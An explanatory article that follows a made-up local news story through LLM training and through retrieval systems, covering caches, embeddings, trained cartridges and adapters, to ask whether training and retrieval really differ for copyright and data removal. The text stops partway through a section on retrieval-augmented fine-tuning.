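# Retrieval and training: does the distinction between them hold for modern AI systems?

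## What happens to a document in training and in retrieval

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use other people's writing in two ways. In training, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model to set the internal numbers that determine what it writes. In retrieval, which companies also call grounding, software fetches text when a user asks a question and passes it to the trained model along with the question. A news article on the open web can go through either process or both.

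Companies, courts and publishers mostly treat training and retrieval as different kinds of use. OpenAI runs one crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them), GPTBot, to collect text for training, and another, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search results. A website can allow one and block the other. Anthropic has three: one for training, one for its search index, and one that fetches a page when a user's question requires it. American judges have issued several rulings on training, but none had issued a comparable one on retrieval as of July 2026, according to *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Publishers complain that readers who get an answer from a chatbot have no reason to visit the site behind it, as the legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz describes on his blog TechnoLlama. CNN is suing Perplexity, which makes an "answer engine",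 for using its stories without permission, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

To see whether training and retrieval differ in their technology or only in their labels, we can follow one document through both. The document is a made-up example, a 1,000-token article about a council vote to close a footbridge, published on a small local news site called the Aldermoor Courier. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, which can be a short word, part of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. A thousand tokens make about 750 English words.

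### The article in training

A crawler first collects the page from the web. Many developers take their web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive. The best-documented recent case is Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers at the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of the work. They began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, which held 252.6 billion documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Each document was a raw web page, with its menus and formatting code. Software extracted the readable text and discarded the rest.

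The team then filtered out pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. These filters removed 84.6% of the collection. Next the team removed duplicates, which are common because Common Crawl revisits the same sites. It deleted exact copies, then kept only the most recently crawled version in each group of near-copies. If a neighbouring paper had reprinted the footbridge story, this step would have removed one version. A last pass cut repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, such as a long standard footer. About 9.7 billion documents remained.

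Classifiers then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. The team drew its final mix from these bins, and better pages were more likely to be included, sometimes more than once. The mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of the original count and one in three of the distinct pages. Whether a footbridge story is included depends largely on the score a small automatic classifier gives it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same sequence for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, but adds a filter, a fine-tuned language model that removes adverts and navigation bars line by line.

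If the article gets through, a tokeniser splits it into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, turning the article into a sequence of 1,000 whole numbers. The same list can turn the numbers back into the article, word for word. The article would make up about one part in six billion of the Olmo mix, which has 5.93 trillion tokens.

A language model is a very large mathematical function. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives a small example of a function, 2x + 5, which has the general form ax + b, with 2 and 5 as its parameters. Changing them to 4 and 7 gives a different result for the same x. The numbers in a language model that correspond to a and b are called its weights. The larger Olmo 3 model has about 32 billion of them, and a new model's weights start out random.

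Training consists of guessing the next token. At every position in the article the model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. A quantity called the loss records how poor the guesses were:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token that really stands at position t, θ stands for all the weights, and N is the number of guesses. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the sum. One that it gave 0.2 adds 1.61. The computer then works out the gradient, ∇L, which shows for every single weight whether nudging it upwards would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers it:

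θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L

The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. (Real training software adds refinements to this formula, but the principle is the same.)

A training step small enough to do by hand shows what the article contributes. Suppose the model has processed "The council voted to close the" and is choosing between two candidates, "school" with a score of 1.386 and "bridge" with a score of 0. To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises e to each score and divides by the total. That gives 4 and 1, so "school" has a probability of 0.8 and "bridge" 0.2. The article continues with "bridge", so the loss is 1.61. The gradient for each score is its probability, minus 1 in the case of the correct token, which gives +0.8 for "school" and −0.8 for "bridge". With a learning rate of 0.5, the score of "school" falls to 0.986 and that of "bridge" rises to 0.4. The loss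 falls to 1.03 and the probability of "bridge" rises to 0.36, so the model is now a bit more likely to continue the sentence as the Courier did.

A real model computes each score from its billions of weights, and the same push travels back through the calculation to all of them. The push is also far weaker. Olmo's larger model processed about 8 million tokens per step, so the article would account for roughly one part in 8,000 of a single gradient, and the learning rate never exceeded 0.0006. The whole run took somewhat under 700,000 steps. The weights never receive the article's push on its own, only the sum of the pushes from all the text in a step.

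After this long stage, called pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of data. The Olmo team used instructions, worked reasoning and pairs of better and worse answers to turn a text predictor into something that responds helpfully. The footbridge story isn't used at this stage. Fine-tuning doesn't need the original training data, as Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) notes, but it starts from weights that the story helped to set. The whole process took about 56 days for the larger Olmo 3 Think model. The developer then releases the model, either by publishing the weights for anyone to download or by keeping them on its own servers and answering questions over the internet. The Olmo team also published its training data, which is unusual.

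### The article in retrieval

This process also starts with a crawler, possibly on the same visit. If a site admits both of OpenAI's bots, the company may use a single crawl for training and for search. At that point there is one copy of the Courier's page, and nothing in it shows how it will be used.

To make the page findable, software cuts it into passages. The design in *Search Is Not Retrieval* (2025) uses windows of about 150 tokens, with a new one starting every 100 tokens. The overlap is meant to keep important sentences from being lost at the boundary between two passages. The footbridge story yields ten passages, the last shorter than the rest. A separate model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of typically 768 or 1,024 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores these lists in an index, each with a pointer to its source.

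Then a user asks, "Can I still cross the Aldermoor footbridge?" In the system described in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model first decides whether the request needs a search. News and prices do, while settled facts normally don't. Systems often change the question before searching. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to do this: rewording it, splitting it into parts, adding related terms, or writing an imaginary answer and searching for text that resembles it. Google's model issues several related queries at once, so a question about a weedy lawn also triggers a search for the best herbicides.

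The system embeds the query the same way as the passages and looks for the passages whose lists of numbers are closest to the query's. One common measure multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. With embeddings of only two numbers, the query might be (0.6, 0.8), the passage on the closure date (0.8, 0.6) and a passage from a soup recipe (−0.6, 0.8). The closure-date passage scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the recipe −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, so the closure-date passage ranks higher. A second program may then re-rank the best candidates more thoroughly. Some products work differently. Google relies on the index and ranking of its ordinary search engine. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes systems that run a web search first, fetch the resulting pages, and only then cut and embed them.

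The system then joins the selected passages to the user's question in the context, which is the text a model receives as input for one answer. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) calls the result an "augmented prompt". The whole design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Olmo 3 accepts a context of about 65,000 tokens, enough for more than 400 such passages.

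From here the model computes a probability for each next token, given the tokens so far, using the same function and weights as in training. But it computes no loss or gradient, and its weights don't change. In the miniature ax + b, the article is now the input x, whereas in training it changed a and b.

The user reads that the bridge closes on 3 March and sees a link to the Courier. Anthropic's tool attaches the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the text the answer relies on. The search results stay in the context for any follow-up questions. If another user asks about the bridge tomorrow, the system searches again.

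### Every copy on both paths

The table lists the copies that each process makes. One figure in it needs explaining. Ettinger and colleagues report a training speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each processor for the larger model, and most of the run used 1,024 processors. Together, the processors handle about 2 million tokens a second, so a batch of 8 million takes about four seconds.

| Path | Copy of the article | How long it lasts | Who can see it |
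|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Raw page in the crawl | Years, in a public archive; otherwise as long as the company likes | Anyone, in a public archive; otherwise company staff |
| Training | Cleaned text in the data pool | Until the developer deletes it | Developer's staff; anyone, if the developer publishes its data |
| Training | Row of tokens in the final mix | Until the developer deletes it | Developer's staff; anyone, if the developer publishes its data |
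| Training | Batch in the processors' memory | About four seconds | Nobody |
| Training | Effect on the weights (seldom the text itself) | As long as any copy of the model exists | Users, indirectly, in everything the model writes |
| Retrieval | Raw page in the crawl | Until the company replaces or deletes it | Company staff |
| Retrieval | Passages and embeddings in the index | Until the company updates or deletes the entry | Company staff |
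| Retrieval | Passage in the context | One conversation | Usually not the user |
| Retrieval | Link and quotation in the answer | As long as someone keeps the conversation | The user |

Users see less of the context than they might expect. Sidley notes that retrieval happens out of their sight, and Anthropic encrypts the page text that its tool returns to outside developers.

### The five differences

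Training changes a model's weights, and a single gradient step shifts almost all of them. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, no matter how many questions the model answers. Anyone with access to the weight files can check this by comparing them before and after.

A document is also easier to remove from a retrieval system than from a trained model. Once the company deletes the article from the index, later answers no longer draw on it. OpenAI says its systems take about 24 hours to adjust after a site changes its robots.txt, the file that states which crawlers the site admits. A model's weights contain no separate entry for the article that could be deleted. During training, the article's effect on the weights was added to the effects of millions of other tokens, and every later step built on the result. The sure way to remove the article is to train the model again without it. Consistent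 with this, Anthropic tells site owners that blocking its training crawler signals that the site's *future* material should be excluded from its training datasets.

Training affects a model's weights for the life of the model, but the developer can delete the training data once the run is over and the model will work as before. A retrieved passage affects one answer at a time and is gone from the context when the conversation ends, but a retrieval system, as Sidley stresses, needs continuous access to its sources.

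Retrieval and training also differ in whether the article's wording reaches a reader. Retrieval uses a particular text to help answer a particular question, and a piece of that text often appears on the screen. In training, ordinarily, nobody reads the Courier's sentences at any stage. The exception is memorisation, in which the weights store a text closely enough for the model to reproduce it. Creative Commons describes this as generally uncommon.

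A retrieval system can name its sources because it has a record of which passages it put into the context. A model's weights contain no such record of the documents used in training. Ettinger and colleagues say that outsiders can trace Olmo's reasoning back to its training data, but this depends on the team having published the data, since the weights alone would not allow it.

The common view is that these five differences occur together. Sidley compares training data to a textbook, which students read and then leave at home, and retrieved data to the facts printed on an exam paper. Its briefing says that training changes the model's weights, after which the source is no longer needed, while retrieval leaves the model unchanged, needs the source at hand and may repeat its words. The U.S. Copyright Office also analyses copying in training and copying in RAG under separate headings. If the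 common view is right, a rule-maker who knows whether a system is training on a document or retrieving it also knows the answer to all five questions.

However, the mechanics don't guarantee that, because the five are separate facts about a system and a developer can change some without changing the others. A developer who trains on the footbridge story and then publishes the training data, as the Olmo team did with its own, has changed the weights and also let any reader find the Courier's exact words.

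## Caches, indexes and other stores outside the model

Retrieval doesn't always follow the usual pattern of the five differences either, mainly because a retrieval system keeps much more than the passage that enters one conversation. Some of its stores hold the page as text. Others hold numbers computed from the text, and the least text-like of these come from gradient descent, the method that also sets a model's weights.

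### The index and its embeddings

A company that answers questions from an index has to keep the article's words as well as its embeddings, because the language model takes text as input. The footbridge story's ten passages overlap, so together they contain 1,450 tokens, almost one and a half times as many as the article itself.

The article is about 4.5 kilobytes of text, but its embeddings, ten lists of 1,024 numbers at four bytes a number, take up 41 kilobytes. Even so, people who build these systems commonly assume that an embedding keeps a passage's meaning but loses its wording, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026). If that were right, a company could delete the text, keep the embeddings, and no longer hold anything readable.

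Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that short texts can often be recovered from their embeddings. They trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and a second to improve the guess. The system embeds the guess, and the second model uses the difference between that embedding and the original text's embedding to write a better guess. The system repeats this several times. In their best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

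Elaasar and Lopes applied the same method to current commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral. Preparing the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five processors. They tested the method on texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 in each of five categories. From OpenAI's embeddings, they recovered 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones word for word (ignoring capitals and spacing), compared with 31.6% and 18.5% from Mistral's. Inexact results still resembled the original, and prose averaged above 87 out of 100 on a standard measure of similarity for every model. Code was much harder to recover.

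These texts are short. The Courier's passages are about ten times as long, and an embedding is the same length for any passage, so word-for-word recovery of a whole passage is probably rarer. The attacker also needs some access to the embedding model, or a set of leaked examples. But newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two: ALGEN, which needs only a small number of leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text, which needs no leaked examples and no training stage. A company that deletes the article's text but keeps its embeddings can't safely say that it has deleted the article.

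### Key-value caches

When a model processes a text, each of its layers (the successive stages of the calculation) computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To predict the next token, the model compares the current position with the keys of all the earlier tokens and averages their values, giving the closest matches the most weight. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

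It is enormous next to the text. Take a model with 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values ("heads") of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes a number. For one token that makes:

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 MB per token, or about 330 MB for the footbridge story, which is about 70,000 times the size of its text. Smaller models need less memory. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) puts the cache for 1,000 tokens at about 148 MB in a model with 8 billion weights.

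OpenAI tells developers that its cache stores these numbers, "not the tokens themselves". This is accurate, but the numbers give the tokens away. In the first layer, a token's value depends only on the token and the model's weights, as Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Shuffling Fails*. Anyone with the weights can compute the value for every token in the vocabulary and look up the ones in the cache. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, reconstructed real users' chat messages almost perfectly from the cache of a single layer, whether they took the first, the middle or the last. With the weights of a different model, their results were no better than guesses. So a cache is a copy of the text in a code that the model's weights can undo, and the company that keeps the cache normally has the weights. (OpenAI encrypts cached data that it keeps in its machines'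 local storage.)

The cache of one passage can also contain traces of the text before it. In a small test in *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a model processed a prompt containing a family name, then a passage without it. The researchers kept only the passage's part of the cache, and the model could still reproduce names from it. If the Courier's article came before another passage in the same context, deleting the article's part of the cache might not remove everything that came from the article.

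### Renting out the cache

AI companies sell the reuse of these caches as prompt caching. If a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the company loads the stored cache and charges less for that text. On most of OpenAI's recent models, writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading from it costs 0.1 times. Sending the same long opening in ten requests therefore costs 2.15 times the normal price of sending it once, instead of ten times.

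Copyright law treats some short-lived copies more leniently than lasting ones, so it matters how long caches are kept. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, entries last five minutes by default or one hour at a higher price, and the company holds them in memory and deletes them promptly after they expire. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on its recent models, or at least 12 hours at a higher price, and may keep them longer. On some older models the limit is 24 hours. Google Cloud creates some caches automatically and removes them within 24 hours, but on certain models it first moves entries from memory to durable storage. Caches that developers set up themselves last 60 minutes unless the developer extends them, with no maximum. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, writes caches to hard disks and clears unused ones after a few hours to a few days. When it introduced the service,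 DeepSeek (2024) explained that a model design that shrinks the cache had made disk storage practical.

Anthropic restarts the five-minute lifetime, free of charge, each time a request uses the entry, so a popular document can stay cached for days if someone asks about it every few minutes. The footbridge story alone would be too short for OpenAI's cache, which has a minimum of 1,024 tokens, but it would qualify once a developer put a paragraph of instructions in front of it.

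Ordinary retrieval benefits little from prompt caching, because different questions bring up different passages in a different order, so the prompts no longer begin the same way. Some systems instead store a separate cache for each document or passage, as in *TurboRAG* (2024), which computes them in advance. These caches can be reused often if requests concentrate on a few documents, and in a test on Wikipedia in *RAGCache* (2024), a small fraction of the articles drew most of the requests. However, joining separately made caches makes answers worse, according to *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026), because the model processed each passage without seeing the others.

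*Don't Do RAG* (2024) proposes dropping the search and using cache-augmented generation instead. A developer picks a collection small enough to fit in the model's context, runs the model over all of it once, and saves the cache on disk or in memory. Each user's question then goes at the end of the context. A 65,000-token context, like Olmo 3's, would hold 65 stories the length of the Courier's. Their cache would take up 21 GB with the 80-layer model described above.

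Nobody would call this training, but the system no longer fetches anything when a user asks a question. Removing text is also harder than with an index. The cached numbers for each token depend on the tokens before it, so to properly remove the footbridge story from the middle, the developer has to recompute the cache for everything after it. And if the council postpones the closure, answers will give the old date until the developer rebuilds the cache. *Enhancing Cache-Augmented Generation (CAG) with Adaptive Contextual Compression for Scalable Knowledge Integration* (2025) points out this weakness.

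### Caches that learn a document

All the caches so far hold what the model computed as it processed the text. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained the cache instead. They initialized a key-value cache, with far fewer positions than the document has tokens, from the cache of the document's opening. They then adjusted the cache by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights frozen.

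The model writes its own training material. Software cuts the document into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens, puts one piece at a time into the context, and prompts the model to ask a question about it and answer it. Then comes distillation. For every token of these exchanges the software compares two sets of probabilities from the same model. The teacher is the model with the piece of text in its context, and the student is the model with only the trained cache, or cartridge. The loss at each token measures the gap between them, summed over every token that could come next:

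L = Σ p(teacher) · ln [ p(teacher) / p(student) ]

Suppose the question is when the footbridge closes. With the article in its context the model gives "March" a probability of 0.9 and "May" 0.1, but with a fresh cartridge it gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), which comes to 1.15. When training has brought the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is down to 0.04. The update rule is the one from pretraining, except that it now moves Z, the numbers in the cartridge, and leaves θ alone:

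Z(new) = Z(old) − η · ∇L

On test collections of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, the model answered as well with a cartridge as with the text in its context, and the cartridge took 38.6 times less memory on average. Training a cartridge for a model with 8 billion weights took about 30 minutes on eight high-end processors. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried training the cache to predict the document token by token, as in pretraining. This cartridge memorised the text almost perfectly, in 107 times less space than an ordinary cache, but was poor at answering other kinds of question. A trained cache can therefore contain a work's exact wording even though the model's weights have not changed.

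Hardalov and colleagues, at Amazon, compared cartridges with ordinary retrieval. They made a cartridge for each document, used a normal search to find the relevant documents, and loaded their cartridges in place of the text. On questions about fictional patient records, ordinary retrieval got 75.4% right with 9,860 tokens of retrieved text. Cartridges did as well in the space of 2,673 tokens, and a more compressed set reached 76.5% in the space of 566. Cartridges also scored higher on long stories and articles (75.3% to 73.9%). Ordinary text was better for technical support questions (73.2% to 71.0%), where the answer is often an exact phrase, and for company accounts full of figures. When the right document was already picked out, 100-fold compression did not lower accuracy on the technical notes. At that rate the footbridge story would shrink to ten positions, or 3.3 MB in the 80-layer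 model, still about 700 times the size of its text.

The team also trained 20 patients' cartridges together and then loaded only some of them, to test what the model could do without a document's cartridge. The model answered 78% to 87% of questions correctly when the patient's cartridge was loaded and 27% to 31% when it wasn't. It had scored 37.5% with no records at all, so nothing useful about the missing patients seems to have leaked into the other cartridges.

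Findings differ somewhat on whether separately trained cartridges work together. Eyuboglu and colleagues combined them in pairs and got sensible answers. When Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 at once, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 26.0%, close to chance, and only joint training prevented this. The pairs may have worked simply because two cartridges are few enough to combine without joint training.

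Trained caches impair a model's answers to unrelated questions more than plain retrieved text does. In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) loaded a cartridge and asked questions unrelated to its document. The model did worse on general knowledge and followed instructions less well than it did with the full irrelevant document in its context. It sometimes attributed an answer to the document that the document didn't contain. Two remedies undid much of the damage: mixing about 5% general examples into the cartridge's training, and using a small program to load the cartridge only when the question calls for it.

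It is hard to say whether the system has learned the document or only stored it. If training means changing a model's weights, no training took place. But gradient descent produced the cartridge, the model can answer from it without the original document, and nobody can remove a single sentence from the file. Hardalov and colleagues warn that it is unclear how much confidential material someone could extract from a cartridge. But a cartridge is also a separate file that a company can delete in a second. Under a law about changes to weights, cartridges would count as retrieval, while under a law about learning from a work, they would count as training. The same method also works, though less well, on an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, and that would count as training under either law.

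### Stores that make removal possible

Some researchers have kept text apart from a model's main weights precisely so that they can take it out again. An early design is kNN-LM, from Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues' *Generalization through Memorization* (2020). Their system runs a trained model over a collection of text and records, at every position, the model's internal list of numbers and the token that came next. Later, when the model is writing, the system finds the recorded positions most like the current one and blends the tokens that followed them into the model's own probabilities:

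p = λ · p(neighbours) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

Before its training step on the footbridge story, the miniature model gave "bridge" a probability of 0.2 after "The council voted to close the". If the nearest recorded positions all come from the Courier and continue with "bridge", and λ is 0.25, the blended probability is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. The training step raised the model's probability by a similar amount, to 0.36. But deleting the Courier's 1,000 entries from the store returns the blended probability to exactly 0.2.

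Min, Gururangan and colleagues used an external store as a legal strategy in *SILO Language Models* (2023). They trained a model on 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put copyrighted books and news in a separate store that the system consults only when generating text. On kinds of text that the licensed data lacked, the model alone did much worse than one trained on a broader mix. The store closed 90% of that gap, and emptying it would reopen the gap. SILO still stores full copies of the books and can output their next word, but the developer can respond to a complaint by deleting entries.

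*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the institute behind Olmo 3, moves the removable part back into the weights. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning it has several blocks of weights and a routing component that picks which blocks process each token. A data owner, such as a newspaper group, starts from a shared public model, trains a block on its own articles and its own machines, and shares the block but not the articles. The developer adds it to the others without joint training and can remove it just as easily. When the researchers removed the news block, the model did worse on a news task and about as well as before on unrelated ones. The newspaper group can withdraw its block at any time, but removing a single article, such as the footbridge story, requires training the block again.

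The table checks each store against the five differences, using the footbridge story as the document. Most of these stores do not change the model's weights, but we can infer little from that about the other four differences.

| Store | Do the weights change? | Can the company remove the story? | How long does it last? | Can its wording reach a reader? | Can the system name it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
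| Index of text and embeddings | No | Yes, if it deletes both | Until the company updates the entry | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt cache | No | Yes, and the entry usually expires anyway | Minutes to days; longer if the developer pays | Yes | Yes, if the cached text includes the source |
| Preloaded collection | No | Only by rebuilding the cache | Until the next rebuild | Yes | Yes, if the cached text includes the source |
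| Trained cache | No, but gradient descent sets the cache | Yes, if the story has its own file | As long as the company keeps the file | Sometimes | The document, but not the sentence |
| kNN-LM or SILO store | No | Yes, entry by entry | Until the company deletes the entries | Yes | Yes, if each entry records its source |
| Separately trained block | Yes | Only along with the rest of the block | As long as the company keeps the block | If the block has memorised it | The block's owner at most |

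## Retrieved text that changes the model

Suppose the Courier allows an AI company's search crawler but blocks its training crawler. This choice makes sense as long as retrieving a text doesn't change the model. Ordinary retrieval doesn't, but several newer methods use the fetched text to change the model's weights. The change may last for one conversation or for the life of the model, and the Courier's permission fits some of these methods much better than others.

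### Reading as a temporary weight change

There is an argument that even ordinary retrieval changes the weights. It is based on the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Each layer first runs attention, which compares keys and averages values, to collect information from earlier tokens into one list of numbers. The layer then multiplies that list by a grid of weights, W. An article in the context affects this multiplication only by changing the list.

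Call the list a if the article is in the context and b if it isn't. With the article the layer computes Wa, and without it Wb. Now leave the article out and add this to W instead:

ΔW = W(a − b)bᵀ / |b|²

Here bᵀ is the list b written as a row, and |b|² is the sum of the squares of its numbers, which equals bᵀb. Multiplying the new weights by b gives:

(W + ΔW)b = Wb + W(a − b) · (bᵀb / |b|²) = Wb + Wa − Wb = Wa

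So the altered layer produces the same output without the article as the original layer produced with it. For example, let W be (2, 1), a be (3, 1) and b be (1, 2). Then Wa is 7 and Wb is 4. The formula gives ΔW = 3 × (1, 2) / 5 = (0.6, 1.2), so the new weights are (2.6, 2.2). Multiplying them by b gives 2.6 + 4.4 = 7, which equals Wa.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that this is the smallest change to W that has the effect, and worked out the extra terms for a full stack of layers. They checked the result on a 10-layer transformer that predicts numbers from examples in its context. Its layers gave the same outputs, to within about a millionth, when the examples were removed and the weights altered instead. When the team fine-tuned the model on the same examples by ordinary gradient descent, the error fell in much the same way, and the two sets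 of weight changes pointed in similar directions. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the formula to every token position and to layers more like those of real models, though only for a single step of generation.

The formula doesn't show that a company that retrieves the footbridge story is training on it. The processors multiply W by a, as they would for any input, and never compute ΔW, which belongs to a different calculation that would have given the same result. The change also differs for every token. If the next token has a = (1, 4) and b = (2, 1), the layer should output 6, but the weights that worked for the previous token give 7.4. The formula now requires a ΔW of (0.4, 0.2). No single set of weights represents the article, and none of these sets remains after the answer is complete.

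The formula also works for any context and any weights, including a new model's random weights. A shopping list pasted into a chat "changes the weights" in this sense as much as the Courier's article does, so a definition of training that included this would include every use of a language model. This is ordinary retrieval described differently, so permission to retrieve covers it.

But developers can turn the description into a real change. Dherin and colleagues calculated the one ΔW that best fits many different tokens and called it a thought patch. On a one-layer model, the patch's effect on new inputs came closer to that of the context as they fitted it to more examples, up to 100. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) applied such patches to tasks such as translation and used them to add new facts to a model. A developer who makes a patch from the footbridge story and saves it has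 changed the model in the ordinary sense.

### Training during a conversation

In test-time training, the model takes gradient steps on the text in its context. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, apply this to texts too long to process efficiently with full attention. Their system splits the text into batches of about 1,000 tokens, computes the next-token loss used in pretraining on each batch, and updates the weights slightly. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers change, and a frozen block beside them preserves what the model learned earlier. Ordinary attention still covers the latest 8,000 tokens. The team chose starting weights that give a low loss after the gradient steps.

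The footbridge story would fill about one batch, so it would account for nearly a whole gradient step, compared with one part in 8,000 of a step in Olmo's pretraining.

With a context of 128,000 tokens, a model of 3 billion weights predicted text slightly better than a comparable model with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. But it recalled details poorly. When asked for a pass-key hidden somewhere in the 128,000 tokens, it succeeded 6% of the time, against 99% for full attention. At 8,000 tokens, where its attention could still reach the key, it always succeeded. Tandon and colleagues compare the model to a student who has forgotten a lecturer's first word but kept the intuition. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) has a related aim, which is to help a model use evidence in its context that it otherwise fails to use in its answer.

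Technically this is training, by gradient descent on the article's sentences. But if the operator restores the starting weights when the conversation ends, the Courier is no worse off than with ordinary retrieval, and the model is less able to repeat the article's wording from the changed weights. If the operator keeps the changed weights for the next user, it is training on its users' search results. Permission to retrieve reasonably covers the version with a reset, but the Courier can't tell from an answer whether the operator reset the weights.

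### Adapters made from a document

The usual kind of adapter, called LoRA, consists of two thin grids of add-on weights, A and B, which the software multiplies together and adds to a layer's own:

W′ = W + BA

Making an adapter normally requires fine-tuning. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a hypernetwork, a second network that produces the adapter directly, on about 3.2 million passages with questions about them. For each question, they compared the model with the passage in its context to the model with only the adapter, and adjusted the hypernetwork to reduce the difference. The trained hypernetwork turns a new document into an adapter in under a second, with no gradient step.

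On short passages, the model with only the adapter scored 82.5% of what it scored with the passage in its context. On long documents, the figure ranged from about 85% on one set of questions to about half on two others, one of them about research papers. A version trained specifically to recall a four-digit number found it almost perfectly in 40,000 tokens of filler, so an adapter can hold exact details when it is trained to. The adapters also hurt performance in one test, where the model scored about a quarter lower with an adapter made from an unrelated book chapter than with that chapter in its context.

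Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, trained for exact wording from the start. In the first stage, the model has to write out the whole original text using only the adapter. Partway through this training, one version reached a perplexity of 1.32 on validation text, an average probability of about 0.76 (1/1.32) for the correct next token. After further training on questions, the model scored 55.6 with the adapter alone, 69.4 with the text in its context, and 23.2 with neither. Fine-tuning a separate adapter took about 29 seconds per text, a hundred times as long as generating one, and scored only 33.0.

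Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026), in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, used the Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork to turn texts into adapters that let a model answer questions about them. With the adapter for a cacio e pepe recipe, a model asked about the cheese named Pecorino Romano. With an equal mixture of that adapter and one for Japanese noodle soup, it described udon in a Parmesan sauce with heavy cream, which neither recipe contains. A model also wrote abstracts from mixed pairs of physics papers, and it copied about as many of the papers' words when it used the adapters as when it had the papers in its context. For a model with 4 billion weights, each adapter's compact form is about 147,000 numbers. At two bytes a number, that is 295 KB, about 65 times the size of the footbridge story's text.

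Ordinary retrieval can also end with an adapter. *vSFT* (2026) points out that a system can store and edit its material as plain language and generate an adapter only when needed. A company could keep the Courier's article in its index, find it with a normal search, and load it as an adapter for a single answer. Charakorn and colleagues built a hypernetwork that outputs a key-value cache of 20 positions instead of an adapter, and with that cache the model recalled hidden numbers almost perfectly from up to 8,000 tokens. A developer can therefore choose whether the article changes the weights by swapping one component, and the Courier would see no difference.

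Permission to retrieve fits this kind of adapter quite well. The adapter serves one answer, the system knows which article it came from and can print a link, and deleting the file removes it. The fit is worse when a company combines adapters. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Merger* that one adapter per document can take up too much storage when documents keep arriving, and they merge many into a single adapter of fixed size. To delete the footbridge story, the company must then merge the remaining adapters again, which it can do only if it has kept them or their texts.

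### Fine-tuning on retrieved text

Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT) is meant to make a model better at using the documents a search returns. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) compare ordinary retrieval to taking an open-book exam without studying, and their method to studying for it first.

A RAFT training example has a question, one "golden" document that contains the answer, four "distractor" documents that don't, and a worked answer that quotes the golden document. For the Courier, the question might be when the Aldermoor footbridge closes. The documents would be the footbridge story and four others, say on a library closure and a road bridge in another town. The worked answer would quote the Courier's sentence about the closure and conclude "3 March". In some examples, the developer removes the golden document but keeps the answer.

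The model practises predicting the answer with the documents in its context. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) writes out the loss for a later version of the method:

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, question, documents; θ)

Here yₜ is a token of the answer. The documents appear only as conditions, so the loss doesn't score the model on predicting them.

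The training includes distractors because real searches return irrelevant pages. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained with the golden document alone often did worse at test time, when the search returned several documents. The best number of distractors was three for one set of questions and only one for another set.

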